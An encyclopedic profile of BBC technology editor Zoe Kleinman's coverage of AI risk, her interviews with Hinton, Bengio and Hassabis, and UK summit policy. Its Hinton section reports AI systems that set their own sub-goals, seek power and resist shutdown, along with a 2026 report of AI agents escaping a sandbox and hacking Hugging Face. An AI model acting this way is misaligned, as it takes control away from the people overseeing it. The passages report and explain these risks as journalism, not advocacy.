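# Zoe Kleinman's BBC reporting on AI risks and UK AI policy

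## Zoe Kleinman's role at the BBC and the sources for her views

Zoe Kleinman is a British journalist and the technology editor of BBC News. She reports on television, on radio and online about artificial intelligence (AI), cybersecurity, social media and the companies behind them. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, much of her work has covered what the people who build AI expect from it, what harm it does or may do, and how the British government plans to respond. She is a reporter rather than a researcher or campaigner, so her own views on AI have to be inferred from work whose main purpose is to report what other people think.

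Kleinman joined the BBC in 2003. *BBC News appoints Kleinman tech editor* (Ahmed, 2021) lists features editor, web producer and radio presenter among her earlier jobs there. She told the University of Southampton (2020), where she had studied, that by spring 2020 she had worked with the BBC's technology team for about ten years. That March, days before the first national lockdown, a senior editor asked her to join the health reporters "for a little while", and for a time she covered only the coronavirus. The BBC made her technology editor in September 2021.

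Kleinman was the BBC's first technology editor, according to her biography for the Infosys Knowledge Institute podcast episode *The AI Gravy Train, Opportunism, and Innovation with Zoe Kleinman* (2024). Another podcast episode, The Addition's *Meet The BBC’s First-Ever Tech Editor* (2022), has the same claim in its title. Both descriptions come from hosts introducing a guest, and Ahmed wrote only that the BBC had appointed "a technology editor", but nothing contradicts the claim.

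Kleinman is a specialist editor, which at the BBC means the senior reporter on a subject, like the political editor or the economics editor. Some other BBC editors run a programme and decide what goes into it. When a story breaks, news presenters ask the specialist editor what it means. Kleinman therefore has to do more than summarise the facts. She has to say whether a company's claim is plausible, whether an announcement is new, and why a listener with no interest in technology should care.

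### What a BBC editor may say

The BBC allows its journalists to offer professional judgement based on evidence, but not personal opinions on contested questions of public policy. This rule dates back at least to the BBC Trust, which governed the corporation until 2017. According to *BBC Trust tightens online editorial rules for journalists*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, draft guidelines from that period stated that BBC journalists "may not express personal views" because they are the public face of the BBC and audiences judge its impartiality by them.

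The BBC revised its guidelines in 2025. According to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, the aim was to make impartiality a key consideration in all output, not just current affairs, and the BBC now bases impartiality on "good judgement" rather than anything mathematical. As a technology editor, Kleinman therefore doesn't have to give equal time to scientists who fear AI and those who don't, if she can defend the balance she struck.

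The BBC also answers to Ofcom, the UK's media regulator. Ofcom's *Broadcast Code Section 5* requires broadcasters to preserve due impartiality on "major matters relating to current public policy", where "due" means suited to the subject and the programme. Ofcom allows a journalist with expertise in a field to present a programme built on their "authored" opinion, even one outside the mainstream, but a two-minute explanation on the evening news is not such a programme.

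These limits also apply outside work. According to a summary of the BBC's social media guidance by the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law across Europe, people whose work requires impartiality must keep their personal opinions to themselves, whether or not they identify themselves as BBC staff. They may share opinions on an issue in which they have a personal interest, such as a planning decision near their home, if they declare that interest.

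As a BBC editor, Kleinman can say in her own voice whether a new AI model does what its maker claims, because that is a question of evidence. She cannot take a side on whether Parliament should pass an AI law, which is a policy question, though she can lay out the arguments and judge the government's chances of passing one. The chance that AI will one day kill everyone is partly a technical question, but experts disagree so widely, and so much policy depends on the answer, that a flat verdict from her would sound like an opinion.

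Two remarks that Kleinman made outside the BBC show the difference between judging an issue and endorsing a policy. On the Infosys Knowledge Institute podcast, the host, Kate Bevan, asked her whether regulation was ready for the rush of AI companies, and she replied "Absolutely not". She reasoned that social media companies had promised to regulate themselves and failed, and that American lawmakers were openly admitting that they did not understand AI. In October 2023, a week before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, she sat on a panel at Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. When the chair described the invitation to China as controversial, Kleinman answered that it would be "mad to leave China out", since China is too large a player in AI to ignore. The invitation was a current government decision, so her answer comes closer to endorsing a policy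 than she would be likely to come in a news bulletin.

### Where to look for her views

Kleinman's interviews are the most prominent part of her work but the least direct evidence of what she believes. They show what her guests said, while her own contribution is whom she chose to interview, what she asked, and whether she followed up on weak answers. She can ask a hard question about extinction without expecting it, or ask a chief executive a friendly question without trusting the company.

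Kleinman's news reports cover events, such as who signed a declaration or what a minister announced. Her judgement shows only in which critics she quotes and how far down the page the criticism comes. Other people at the BBC also influence these choices, so a single report is poor evidence of her views, but a pattern that recurs over several years is some evidence.

Analysis pieces are a better guide to her views. In these signed articles or passages, a specialist editor interprets the news as well as reporting it, and the BBC sometimes puts the writer's name in the headline. Daily News for Everyone (2026), a blog that reposts the BBC's news feed, listed one from May 2026 whose headline began with her name and called the AI industry "the real winner" of a court case between the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A plain news report would attribute that judgement to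 a quoted source. The BBC permits this kind of judgement because it concerns who gained from an event, not what the law ought to be.

She is most candid in talks and podcasts for other organisations, where she says "in my opinion" and "I don't know". These sources still need some care, because she is speaking off the cuff and the host sets the agenda. Bevan, for instance, asks every guest whether AI will kill us all, so we can learn about Kleinman's priorities from her answer but not from the topic coming up. Infosys, an IT services company, makes its podcast with Topaz, its own AI business. Both the Chatham House panel and the Infosys conversation took place in late 2023, so what she said there about the state of the technology or the prospects for regulation can't be taken as her view in 2026.

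BBC stories often carry two names, and a report by one journalist may include a specialist's comment. When a byline is shared, nobody outside the newsroom can tell who wrote which sentence. A shared byline is therefore good evidence that Kleinman worked on a story, but it only weakly supports attributing any particular view in it to her.

A missing byline is a worse problem, as with the BBC's May 2023 article *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. A copy on the BBC's own feed server has no author's name on it. Most of the text reports what Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told the BBC. Near the end, the writer stops quoting people and explains that chatbots are only one part of AI, and that other systems already choose what streaming services suggest or help insurers set premiums. The writer then warns, "Make no mistake, we are on a speeding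 train right now", and worries that the train may one day build its own tracks.

The passage is analysis, though it isn't labelled as such, and it can safely be described only as BBC coverage. It resembles Kleinman's style. At Chatham House later that year she spoke of AI "coming down the track at all of us very fast", and on the Infosys podcast she also used the example of streaming services. But people who write about AI often mention trains and streaming recommendations, so the resemblance doesn't establish that she wrote the passage. If she did, it would be among the more alarmed things she has written. It is sound practice to credit her with a piece only where a byline, a broadcast credit or a reliable citation names her.

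Many other people at the BBC also cover the subject. Roush (2026) reported in *BBC.com is expanding its tech coverage* that in February 2026 the BBC announced a weekly technology column by Thomas Germain, a senior technology journalist there, and a video podcast that he hosts with the writers Karen Hao and Nicky Woolf. An unsigned BBC article about AI could therefore have come from any of several desks.

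### Four terms

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Most people had already used older kinds of AI, often without noticing. These mainly sorted and predicted, such as by ranking the posts in a feed or suggesting what film to watch next.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those about to follow them, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and discuss chemistry, unlike a system that only reads X-rays. The British government made frontier AI the focus of the Bletchley Park summit.

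Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. The two broad routes to it are misuse by people and loss of human control. On the Chatham House panel, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, described the dangers of both but did not say they could lead to extinction. His examples of misuse were terrorists or other hostile groups using AI for cyberattacks or to design chemical weapons. On loss of control, he explained that nobody yet knew how to build an AI system that reliably behaves as its makers intend, and that this gap connects many of the risks. Without that reliability, a system can go wrong by itself, and it can also obey a stranger when it should refuse.

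Present-day harms are those that AI already causes or is close to causing. They include job losses, bias, false information, harm to people who use chatbots, and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video of a person. Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, argued on the same panel that these harms deserved attention. She thought the summit's focus was "a bit too narrow" because algorithms were already part of everyday life and regulators lacked the capacity to deal with them.

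"Frontier risk" and "extinction risk" are different, though people often treat them as the same. Frontier AI is a class of models, while extinction is a kind of harm, and one model can cause both extinction-level and everyday harm. Bengio's list of dangers from advanced systems included disinformation and disruption to job markets, which most people would consider present-day risks. Bennett called the catastrophic and the everyday risks "very intertwined". The dispute is mostly about which to deal with first, and Kleinman has views on this.

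### From "quirky sci-fi" to daily news

Kleinman's fullest account of how AI entered the news comes from an Infosys Knowledge Institute podcast recorded just over a year after ChatGPT's release. She said AI used to be the "slightly quirky sci-fi, but not really real life part of journalism". By the end of 2023, she said, it had become "absolutely part of the bread and butter of news" and was appearing in stories about health, science, business and the economy. Her own perception had shifted too, she said.

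Her explanation emphasises conversation more than any leap in what the machines could do. AI had for years arranged people's social media feeds and suggested what to watch, but "we haven't actually really spoken to it before and had it talk back", she said, and for many people that was a revelation. She had been watching robots "do things really badly since about 2009", and now they did them less badly. Chatbots still sometimes produced rubbish, but when they worked, they imitated people well enough to become almost a companion for some users. Before that, AI had been something to read about because it was "mad and bonkers" and would never be in the house.

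Older records of her work support this. Ahmed's September 2021 list of her subjects included cybersecurity, robotics, video games, wearables and drones, but did not mention AI separately. The Addition published its interview with her about the changing nature of technology news on 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The show notes refer to Twitter, Mastodon and Substack but not to AI, though they are short and AI may well have come up in the conversation.

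Once AI was everywhere in the news, start-ups pitched Kleinman their latest AI products, and she began asking what about them was actually artificial intelligence. Nine times out of ten, she said, she got no answer. Meanwhile, other companies, some of them very big, tried not to reveal much about what they were doing with AI. She thought the resulting confusion was not helping.

She also reported on AI hardware, including its cost and electricity use. She met the co-owner of a tiny, award-winning business in Northern Ireland whose chatbot builds websites. The co-owner had waited five months for a grant to buy a single GPU, the type of chip that AI systems run on. That same week, Kleinman said, Musk had bought 5,000. On a filming trip to a data centre, she found the ordinary servers loud, but the noise in the aisle of AI machines was like standing underneath an aeroplane. She cited a Dutch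 researcher's calculation that by 2027 the AI industry could be using as much electricity as a country the size of the Netherlands. She warned that this was "slightly putting your finger in the air", but found it believable after hearing the servers.

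## Her interviews with AI researchers and company leaders

On Monday 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced in the New York Times that he had left Google. He spoke to the BBC the same day. According to a BBC video page, he said he could "now just speak freely about what I think the dangers might be". The BBC's written article followed on 2 May. The feed-server copy has no byline, but a citation of the published version lists Kleinman and her colleague Chris Vallance. It's unclear whether Kleinman interviewed Hinton herself, because she and Vallance wrote only that he had made his remarks to "the BBC".

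### Hinton's argument

Hinton began by explaining how machines learn. A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, stores what it has learnt in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Developers can run many copies of one network, give each copy different material and combine the resulting changes, so that every copy gains what the others learnt. Hinton told the BBC that it was "as if you had 10,000 people" and whenever one learnt something, all the others automatically knew it.

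People can't do this, because they have to pass on knowledge by talking, writing or showing, which is slow. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, credited Hinton with explaining the point well and added that human speech carries about 39 bits a second, while computers can exchange knowledge many orders of magnitude faster. He concluded that machines built only on the principles of human intelligence would still become superhuman, because they would also have the advantages of digital hardware.

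The copies pool what they learn while developers are training a model. A chatbot in public use doesn't pass on to everyone what one user has just told it, though the image of the 10,000 people and Hinton's remark that copies share their knowledge "instantly" could make readers think it does. Kleinman and Vallance didn't explain the difference.

Hinton said that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, already had far more general knowledge than any person but was worse at reasoning. He expected its reasoning to improve "quite fast". Chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, "as far as I can tell", he said, but they soon might be.

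A machine with knowledge and reasoning is dangerous only if it also has goals that lead it to do harm. Hinton had told the New York Times that "bad actors" would use AI for "bad things", and the BBC asked him to elaborate. He described what he called a nightmare scenario, in which someone like Vladimir Putin decides to let robots create their own sub-goals. A sub-goal is a step that a system sets itself on the way to the goal people gave it. For example, a delivery robot might decide to charge its battery first. Hinton feared that one sub-goal might eventually be "I need to get more power". The article doesn't include his reason, which is familiar in AI safety research. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well may seek it, and may resist a shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to do either.

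The scenario therefore starts as misuse and ends as loss of control. It doesn't depend on someone like Putin, since any company that wants a useful assistant has good commercial reasons to let it plan its own steps. By October 2026 Hinton had a real example. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of his interview with the Guardian, reports that he cited a group of AI agents that had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said people would have considered that pure fantasy a few years earlier.

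In the 2023 article, Hinton gave no probability that AI would wipe out humanity. He suggested about 10% elsewhere, and in December 2024 he raised this to between 10 and 20% within three decades. In September 2026 he told Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC programme Newsnight that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He had once put the danger 30 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be ten years or less, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

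In his Guardian interview a month later, Hinton again put the risk at 10 to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the number was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he gave a number to show that the risk was serious, not to make a prediction, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. By that account, the figure is closer to a warning than a measurement, and small changes in it between interviews don't mean much.

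### What Hinton did not call for

In March 2023, dozens of people in the AI field, including Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a pause on systems more advanced than those then available. Hinton told the BBC in May that he opposed a halt to AI development because for the time being he expected AI to do far more good than harm. He also said that if everyone in the United States stopped, China would simply gain a big lead.

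The first argument is a reason not to want a pause, and it holds only while the benefits outweigh the risks. The second is a reason to think a pause in one country would fail, and it would still apply if the risks grew. Company leaders also make this second argument, as Kleinman's later interview with Demis Hassabis shows.

Hinton described himself as an expert on the science rather than policy, and said that governments had to ensure that developers built AI "with a lot of thought into how to stop it going rogue". He also said that one reason he left Google was that he was 75 and it was time to retire.

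Hinton praised Google as "very responsible" and said his praise was more credible now that he no longer worked there. Kleinman and Vallance then included a statement from Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, but no independent view of the company's record. They also didn't mention that Google had bought Hinton's company in 2013 for $44 million, which Taylor (2023) did mention in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, an article for the business magazine Fortune. The sale doesn't discredit what Hinton said about Google, but readers would want to know about it.

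The BBC article gave Hinton's caveats a fair amount of space, more than other outlets did when they reported on the interview. Taylor opened with chatbots like ChatGPT that "begin to seek power", whereas Hinton had talked about robots whose owner chose to let them set sub-goals. Taylor also left out Hinton's view that development should continue.

### ChatGPT, AGI and the speeding train

Towards the end of the article, Kleinman and Vallance made an important mistake in their own explanation of the technology. They wrote that "what we are seeing now" was the rise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that can learn to do "a number of things within a remit", and they gave ChatGPT as their example.

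Researchers disagree about the meaning of AGI, but they usually mean a system that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Kleinman and Vallance instead described a general-purpose model, which can handle many kinds of request but may be far worse than a person at some of them. ChatGPT was clearly general-purpose in May 2023, but Hinton had said in the same article that GPT-4 was still worse than people at reasoning, and Bengio estimated that year, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. A reader who accepted the article's definition could reasonably have thought that AGI already existed, and been confused when a company later promised to build it.

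The sentence about the "speeding train" comes a few lines later. Two people wrote the article, so the sentence can't be treated as Kleinman's view alone. It is a partly fair summary of Hinton's view. He was worried about speed, and a train that lays its own tracks is a good image for a machine that sets its own goals. But the sentence begins "Make no mistake", which sounds more certain than Hinton, who had called his power-seeking robots a worst case. The article also ends there, leaving readers with the alarm rather than his judgement that the benefits were larger for the time being.

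Kleinman and Vallance wrote that the pace of AI had surprised even its creators, and then cited an admission by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he did not fully understand everything the company's chatbot Bard did. His admission is weaker evidence of a surprising pace than it looks, because it is hard to explain why a neural network gives a particular answer whether progress is fast or slow.

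### Yoshua Bengio and a disputed headline

Four weeks later, just after Hinton, Bengio and others had signed a short statement on extinction risk, the BBC published an interview with Bengio, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. The article closes with an invitation to follow Kleinman on Twitter, a common way for the BBC to identify a reporter at the time. This is good evidence that she wrote it, though slightly weaker than a byline.

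Bengio was much more specific about policy than Hinton had been. He wanted all companies that build powerful AI to register with the government, which should be able to track and audit their work. He called this the minimum for any other industry, such as aircraft, cars or medicines. He wanted people who work closely with these systems to be certified and have ethics training, which computer scientists don't usually get. He also thought armed forces should not have AI powers. He compared the situation to climate change, saying it would have been better not to put so much carbon into the air, but "it's never too late to improve".

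Bengio rejects the BBC headline, which said he felt "lost" over his life's work. In a later essay, he wrote that this was "a statement I never made", to the BBC or anyone else. He said his actual words were "It is challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially those who, like him, had built their identity around doing something useful for humanity. The BBC article includes the first half of that sentence, then also quotes him as saying "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going".

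The two accounts conflict, though perhaps less than they first appear to. Bengio may never have said he felt lost. He may also have said it in passing and be objecting to the way the headline tied it to his life's work, which the quotation doesn't mention. Only the recording could settle this. The article was close to right on the substance. Bengio wrote in the same essay that he had been changing his mind about whether his work fitted his values, and that it was painful to think he might have contributed to something destructive. But he was reconsidering his work and proposing a licensing system, so he was not lost in the ordinary sense, and the headline made his argument look like a personal crisis. Fortune (2023) used "lost" in a photo caption the same day. The BBC kept the headline through at least six versions of the article. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so Kleinman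 may have had no part in choosing it.

The article includes people who disagreed with Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thought the apocalyptic warnings were overblown. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, wanted society to focus on bias, predictive policing and chatbots that spread misinformation. She called these "very concrete harms" and the destruction of humanity a "hypothetical risk". In the first version, LeCun's view came well down the page, after Bengio's proposals for regulation. Within 32 minutes, the BBC had moved it to directly after Hinton's warnings.

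Kleinman named Luccioni's employer, but in these early versions she did not mention that LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's owner, which was investing heavily in AI. LeCun had held his view for years and may well have been sincere. But readers who learn that Hinton had to leave Google to speak freely ought to learn that LeCun, who disagreed with him, still worked for a technology company.

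### Asking Demis Hassabis about slowing down

Commercial interest is a bigger problem with people who run AI companies. Lists of Kleinman's interviews include Tim Cook of Apple, Dave Baszucki of the games company Roblox, Microsoft president Brad Smith in June 2023, and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, in July 2023. The links to the Smith interview and that first Hassabis interview are dead, so they provide little evidence of how she questions executives.

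Her second interview with Hassabis is better documented. She met him in Delhi in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit. Kleinman and Philippa Wain, a BBC technology producer, reported in *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss* that he wanted more research into the threats from AI "to be done urgently" and "smart regulation" for "the real risks". The article includes a photograph of Kleinman and Hassabis talking. He named two main threats, misuse by bad actors and loss of control over increasingly powerful systems. Hinton had linked the same two threats in his scenario about Putin and the robots. Within two days, Malay Mail published a Turkish news agency's version of the story, *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026).

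The best question in the article was whether Hassabis had the power to slow AI down to give experts more time to work on its problems. He answered that his company had an important role but was "only one player in the ecosystem". The question was good because it was about his own conduct. Any executive can call for more research without losing anything, but Google would lose money, and perhaps its position, by slowing down.

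That is true, but it only partly answers the question. Google could slow its own work or offer to slow down if its rivals did, and Kleinman and Wain didn't report a follow-up about either option. They also didn't report asking which rules would count as "smart", or whether Google would accept any that delayed a product. They quoted Hassabis saying of his company that "we get it more correct than most" without comparing its record with anyone else's. The article is short, and Kleinman may have pressed him harder on camera.

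Hassabis gave a likely reason for his reluctance elsewhere in the interview. He thought the United States and the West were only "slightly" ahead of China, which might need "only a matter of months" to catch up. A company that believes this will find it hard to slow down alone, whatever it thinks of the risks. Hassabis had described this problem a year earlier, when he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe, and that rules work only if most countries agree to them. Kleinman and Wain showed that the international rules he needed were unlikely by quoting Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation in Delhi, who said that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". They left open whether Hassabis would really welcome such rules.

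Four months later another AI executive, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, was more direct about the problem. He told Faisal Islam, not Kleinman, in a BBC interview that the industry had "a gas pedal" but no brake, and that his company wanted to help build one (*Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder*, 2026).

It is hard to know how far to trust these statements. Sceptics suspect that company leaders exaggerate the dangers to make their products seem powerful. But according to 凤凰网, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear was not a marketing trick, and that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the media but are frightened in private. If Coxon is right, an interview is a poor way to find out what an executive believes about extinction, however good the interviewer. The question Hassabis faced in Delhi about slowing down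 partly avoids this problem, because it was about what he had the power to do, not what he privately feared.

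## Her reporting on the AI summits and UK government AI policy

Britain had been trying to broker international rules for AI since 2023. In June of that year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that the country would host the first international summit on AI safety. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic account of British AI regulation, he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". His government also refocused its AI taskforce on safety and appointed the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead it.

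### The Chatham House panel

A week before the summit, the chair of the Chatham House panel asked Kleinman whether Britain could realistically help govern a technology that the United States and China dominate. She said it was easy to "have a bit of a downer" on the idea. Britain had no equivalent of Amazon's cloud business and much less money than the big American companies, but it did have research and talent, and she kept hearing from her contacts that "we are at the table". She agreed with them, and called the summit "a very admirable attempt" to make Britain a kind of arbiter. People who knew Sunak said he was "obsessed" with AI, and she thought he was "absolutely right to be". This was warm praise for a sitting prime minister from a BBC editor, though it was for his attention to AI rather than any particular law.

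She defended the invitation to China because she feared the alternative, "a cosy room full of US Big Tech mates" who already talked to each other. She said the organisers should, in principle, have invited Russia and North Korea too, because nobody knew what they were building. But she added that "they're not going to tell us", which weakens that argument. The case for China was stronger, because China had a large AI industry and might agree to something.

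Kleinman also relayed a proposal she was hearing from many people for a "UN style regulator". She cited Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who wanted a body like the one for climate change. But the UN's climate panel summarises the science for governments and doesn't regulate anyone. In the same panel discussion, Bengio called for a scientific body of that kind and, separately, national regulators who could withdraw a company's licence.

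When an audience member asked what the big risk was, Kleinman said that powerful people, "generally men", would talk about killer robots. She accepted that existential threat was part of the story, but thought many "mundane harms" would arrive first. A woman had told her that day that her 14-year-old son was in trouble because his school thought ChatGPT had written his essay. He denied it and now had to prove he had written it himself. Kleinman was asking where people can go to challenge a decision that an AI tool makes about them. The boy's case doesn't quite fit, since his school accused him, but the question was a good one. Jean Innes, head of the Alan Turing Institute, told the panel that researchers had asked about 4,000 people in Britain what would help them trust AI. The respondents put laws first and the right to appeal to a human second.

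Kleinman was even more worried about office work. She had just watched Microsoft's Copilot assistant write a presentation in 43 seconds, and wondered what would be left for people whose job is to write presentations. Sunak came to share some of this concern after he left office, telling Elliott in *Rishi Sunak On AI* that he wished he had done more to prepare voters for the changes ahead.

Another questioner asked whether companies were shaping the debate in their own interest, and mentioned criticism of the term "frontier AI". Kleinman replied that there was "a hell of a lot of lobbying". Rules can suit a company, she said, because it can later say that it followed them and so is less to blame. She still wanted the companies in the discussion, since they know what they are building. She didn't address the criticism of the term, though it was fair. The leading American developers had named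 their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum, and the British government had renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Kleinman's biggest doubt was whether regulation could keep up with the technology. The Online Safety Bill had taken years, and the technology had changed completely in that time. Bengio had already suggested a way to regulate despite this, in which Parliament would pass broad principles and a regulator with real powers would update the details.

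### Did frontier AI exist?

The Saturday before the summit, the BBC published *Can Rishi Sunak's big summit save us from AI nightmare?*, a preview with no byline. There is good reason to suspect that Kleinman wrote it. The writer quotes Bengio from the panel she sat on, calls for "diversity of thought" as she had, and uses her comparison between AI's electricity demand and that of the Netherlands. But the writer also says that Sunak had "controversially" invited China, days after Kleinman had said that this wasn't controversial at all. The article is therefore best attributed to the BBC rather than to her.

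Kleinman was sceptical but not hostile. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, and the government was already calling it a success to get everyone into one room. She wrote that a signed "Bletchley Park Agreement" that saved the world would probably have to wait for "the movie version". She also complained that AI companies kept the details of their training data secret.

Kleinman made one significant mistake when she described frontier AI as the most advanced systems, "which don't currently exist" but soon might. The government's definition also covered models that only "match" the most advanced ones, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Such models already existed, and Sunak clearly thought so, since he pointed out in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October that only the people making frontier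 models were testing them.

The mistake helped the summit's critics, who said ministers were worrying about distant dangers and neglecting present ones. That objection is stronger if frontier AI is imaginary than if it includes a chatbot that millions of people already use. Bengio had told the panel that it was "very easy" to design toxic chemicals with existing systems.

### Sunak answers questions, then asks them

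Kleinman interviewed Sunak at Downing Street. The BBC article *Rishi Sunak*, published on 1 November, the first day of the summit, names her as the interviewer. Its headline quoted him saying that AI firms could not "mark their own homework", a line he had already used in his Royal Society speech, as Business Recorder reported.

He also claimed that many AI firms had already given Britain access to their models before release. The BBC didn't name the firms, explain what kind of access they had given, or report what the government would do if a model failed a test. His policy was weak on this last point because he had also said in the Royal Society speech that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", so officials might find that a model was dangerous and have no legal power to stop its release.

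Sunak proposed building expertise inside government as an alternative to a law. In that speech, the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he announced an AI Safety Institute that would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. He told Kleinman that Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce that would become the institute, and that it was "investing more" in managing AI risk than any other country. The BBC wrote that he "claimed" Britain was investing more, but did not compare the figure with other countries' spending.

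The same day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It called for cooperation on the risks of frontier AI, and for AI that was "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". China sent a vice-minister, which made the summit less cosy than Kleinman had feared. On the second day, according to City A.M.'s *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*, the prime minister announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release.

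That evening Sunak interviewed Elon Musk for 50 minutes at Lancaster House in London. The encyclopedia article *AI Safety Summit 2023* credits the BBC's report of the event to Kleinman and her colleague Sean Seddon in a citation. Fiji One News also carries the full text, under the title *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will put an end to work*. Musk predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed" and warned that humanoid robots, unlike cars, could chase people up trees. "You're not selling this", Sunak replied. They agreed that future supercomputers would need a "referee".

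Kleinman and Seddon focused mainly on who held the power. They noted that Downing Street had kept television cameras out and released its own footage, and that reporters could watch but not ask questions. The BBC video page *There will come a point when no job is needed* adds that guests from the technology industry could ask them. Kleinman and Seddon wrote that Sunak seemed "slightly bowled over" by Musk, and that from their seats it was hard to tell which man held the power. They found almost no new policy in the conversation, apart from a promise to use AI to improve the government's website.

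This was useful reporting, because the event looked like an interview but had none of an interview's scrutiny. But Kleinman and Seddon didn't ask an economist whether Musk's prediction about work was plausible. They also described him as an investor who had "put money into AI firms", without mentioning that he owned one, xAI, and so had an interest in people believing that AI would soon do every job.

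### "They pulled it off"

Kleinman attended the Bletchley Park summit and discussed it about a month later in an interview for the Infosys Knowledge Institute podcast, released in February 2024. Everyone had been sceptical about Britain's role, she said, but "I think they pulled it off". She thought the conversation had been useful but was "not convinced" that the declaration amounted to very much. Governments had agreed that AI was potentially threatening and needed regulation, she said, but not which threats to tackle first, and she asked what they were going to do.

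Other observers were similarly divided, with Kleinman somewhere in the middle. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* was favourable, but said other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of leadership. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* complained of "a clear lack of steps" towards regulation.

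She was right that the declaration committed nobody to much, but the summit also produced the testing agreement and the new institute. These were the most practical answers to her question, and she didn't discuss them in the podcast. The United States announced its own safety institute at about the same time. The private sessions were also less fixated on distant dangers than critics had expected. Poppy Gustafsson, who ran the cybersecurity company Darktrace, had worried about such a focus beforehand but found the discussions more "measured", according to LBC's *AI Safety Summit discussions not focused on killer robots, says Darktrace boss* (2023).

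Kleinman's most original criticism was about training data, the text and images from which AI models learn. She asked Sunak's representatives, who organised the summit, why it wasn't on the agenda. By her account, they answered, "Data's really hard", and said that international cooperation on it was so difficult that "we are not fixing that". She didn't name the representatives, but Sunak had appointed two. One of them, Matt Clifford, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the summit (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

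She thought this was a mistake because data was "at the absolute heart" of AI, and a model trained on rubbish will produce rubbish. Organisations with good material, including, she said, the BBC, were "pulling up the drawbridge". "If all the decent data is taken away, what is left?" she asked. The BBC pays journalists for its reports and didn't want AI companies to take them for free.

The need for good training data can conflict with the need for permission to use it. An AI company can improve a model by training it on good journalism, but if it has to ask first, the owner may refuse or charge too much. Kleinman saw the conflict but didn't suggest how to resolve it. The officials also had a point, since copyright law differs between countries and a two-day summit could hardly have harmonised it. They could still have asked companies to disclose what they train on, which would have helped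 with both problems.

In 2025, whether AI companies should need permission to use creative work became a major political dispute in Britain. The government wanted to attract AI companies, while artists and publishers wanted control over their work. Like any large publisher, the BBC had a direct financial interest in the outcome. That interest is relevant when reading its coverage, including Kleinman's, though she had been open about it.

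### From safety to growth

On the podcast, Kleinman said she wasn't writing the summits off yet, because there were two more to come. Britain co-hosted the first of these, in Seoul in May 2024. TechInformed noted that the organisers had dropped "safety" from the name, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that they added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda.

Even so, the Seoul summit produced a partial answer to her question about what anyone was going to do. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, promised to explain how they assess risks and which ones they consider "intolerable". They also promised not to release a system if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits, Malaysia's The Star reported in *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but the companies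 would choose the limits themselves, which was close to self-assessment.

The Seoul summit did less well on Kleinman's other test, which was who took part. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, backed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, did not attend the Paris summit in February 2025. He had published an AI Opportunities Action Plan the month before. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* described the plan as putting innovation "front and centre" and barely mentioning safety. His government was also telling regulators to promote growth and changing planning rules to make data centres easier to build, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

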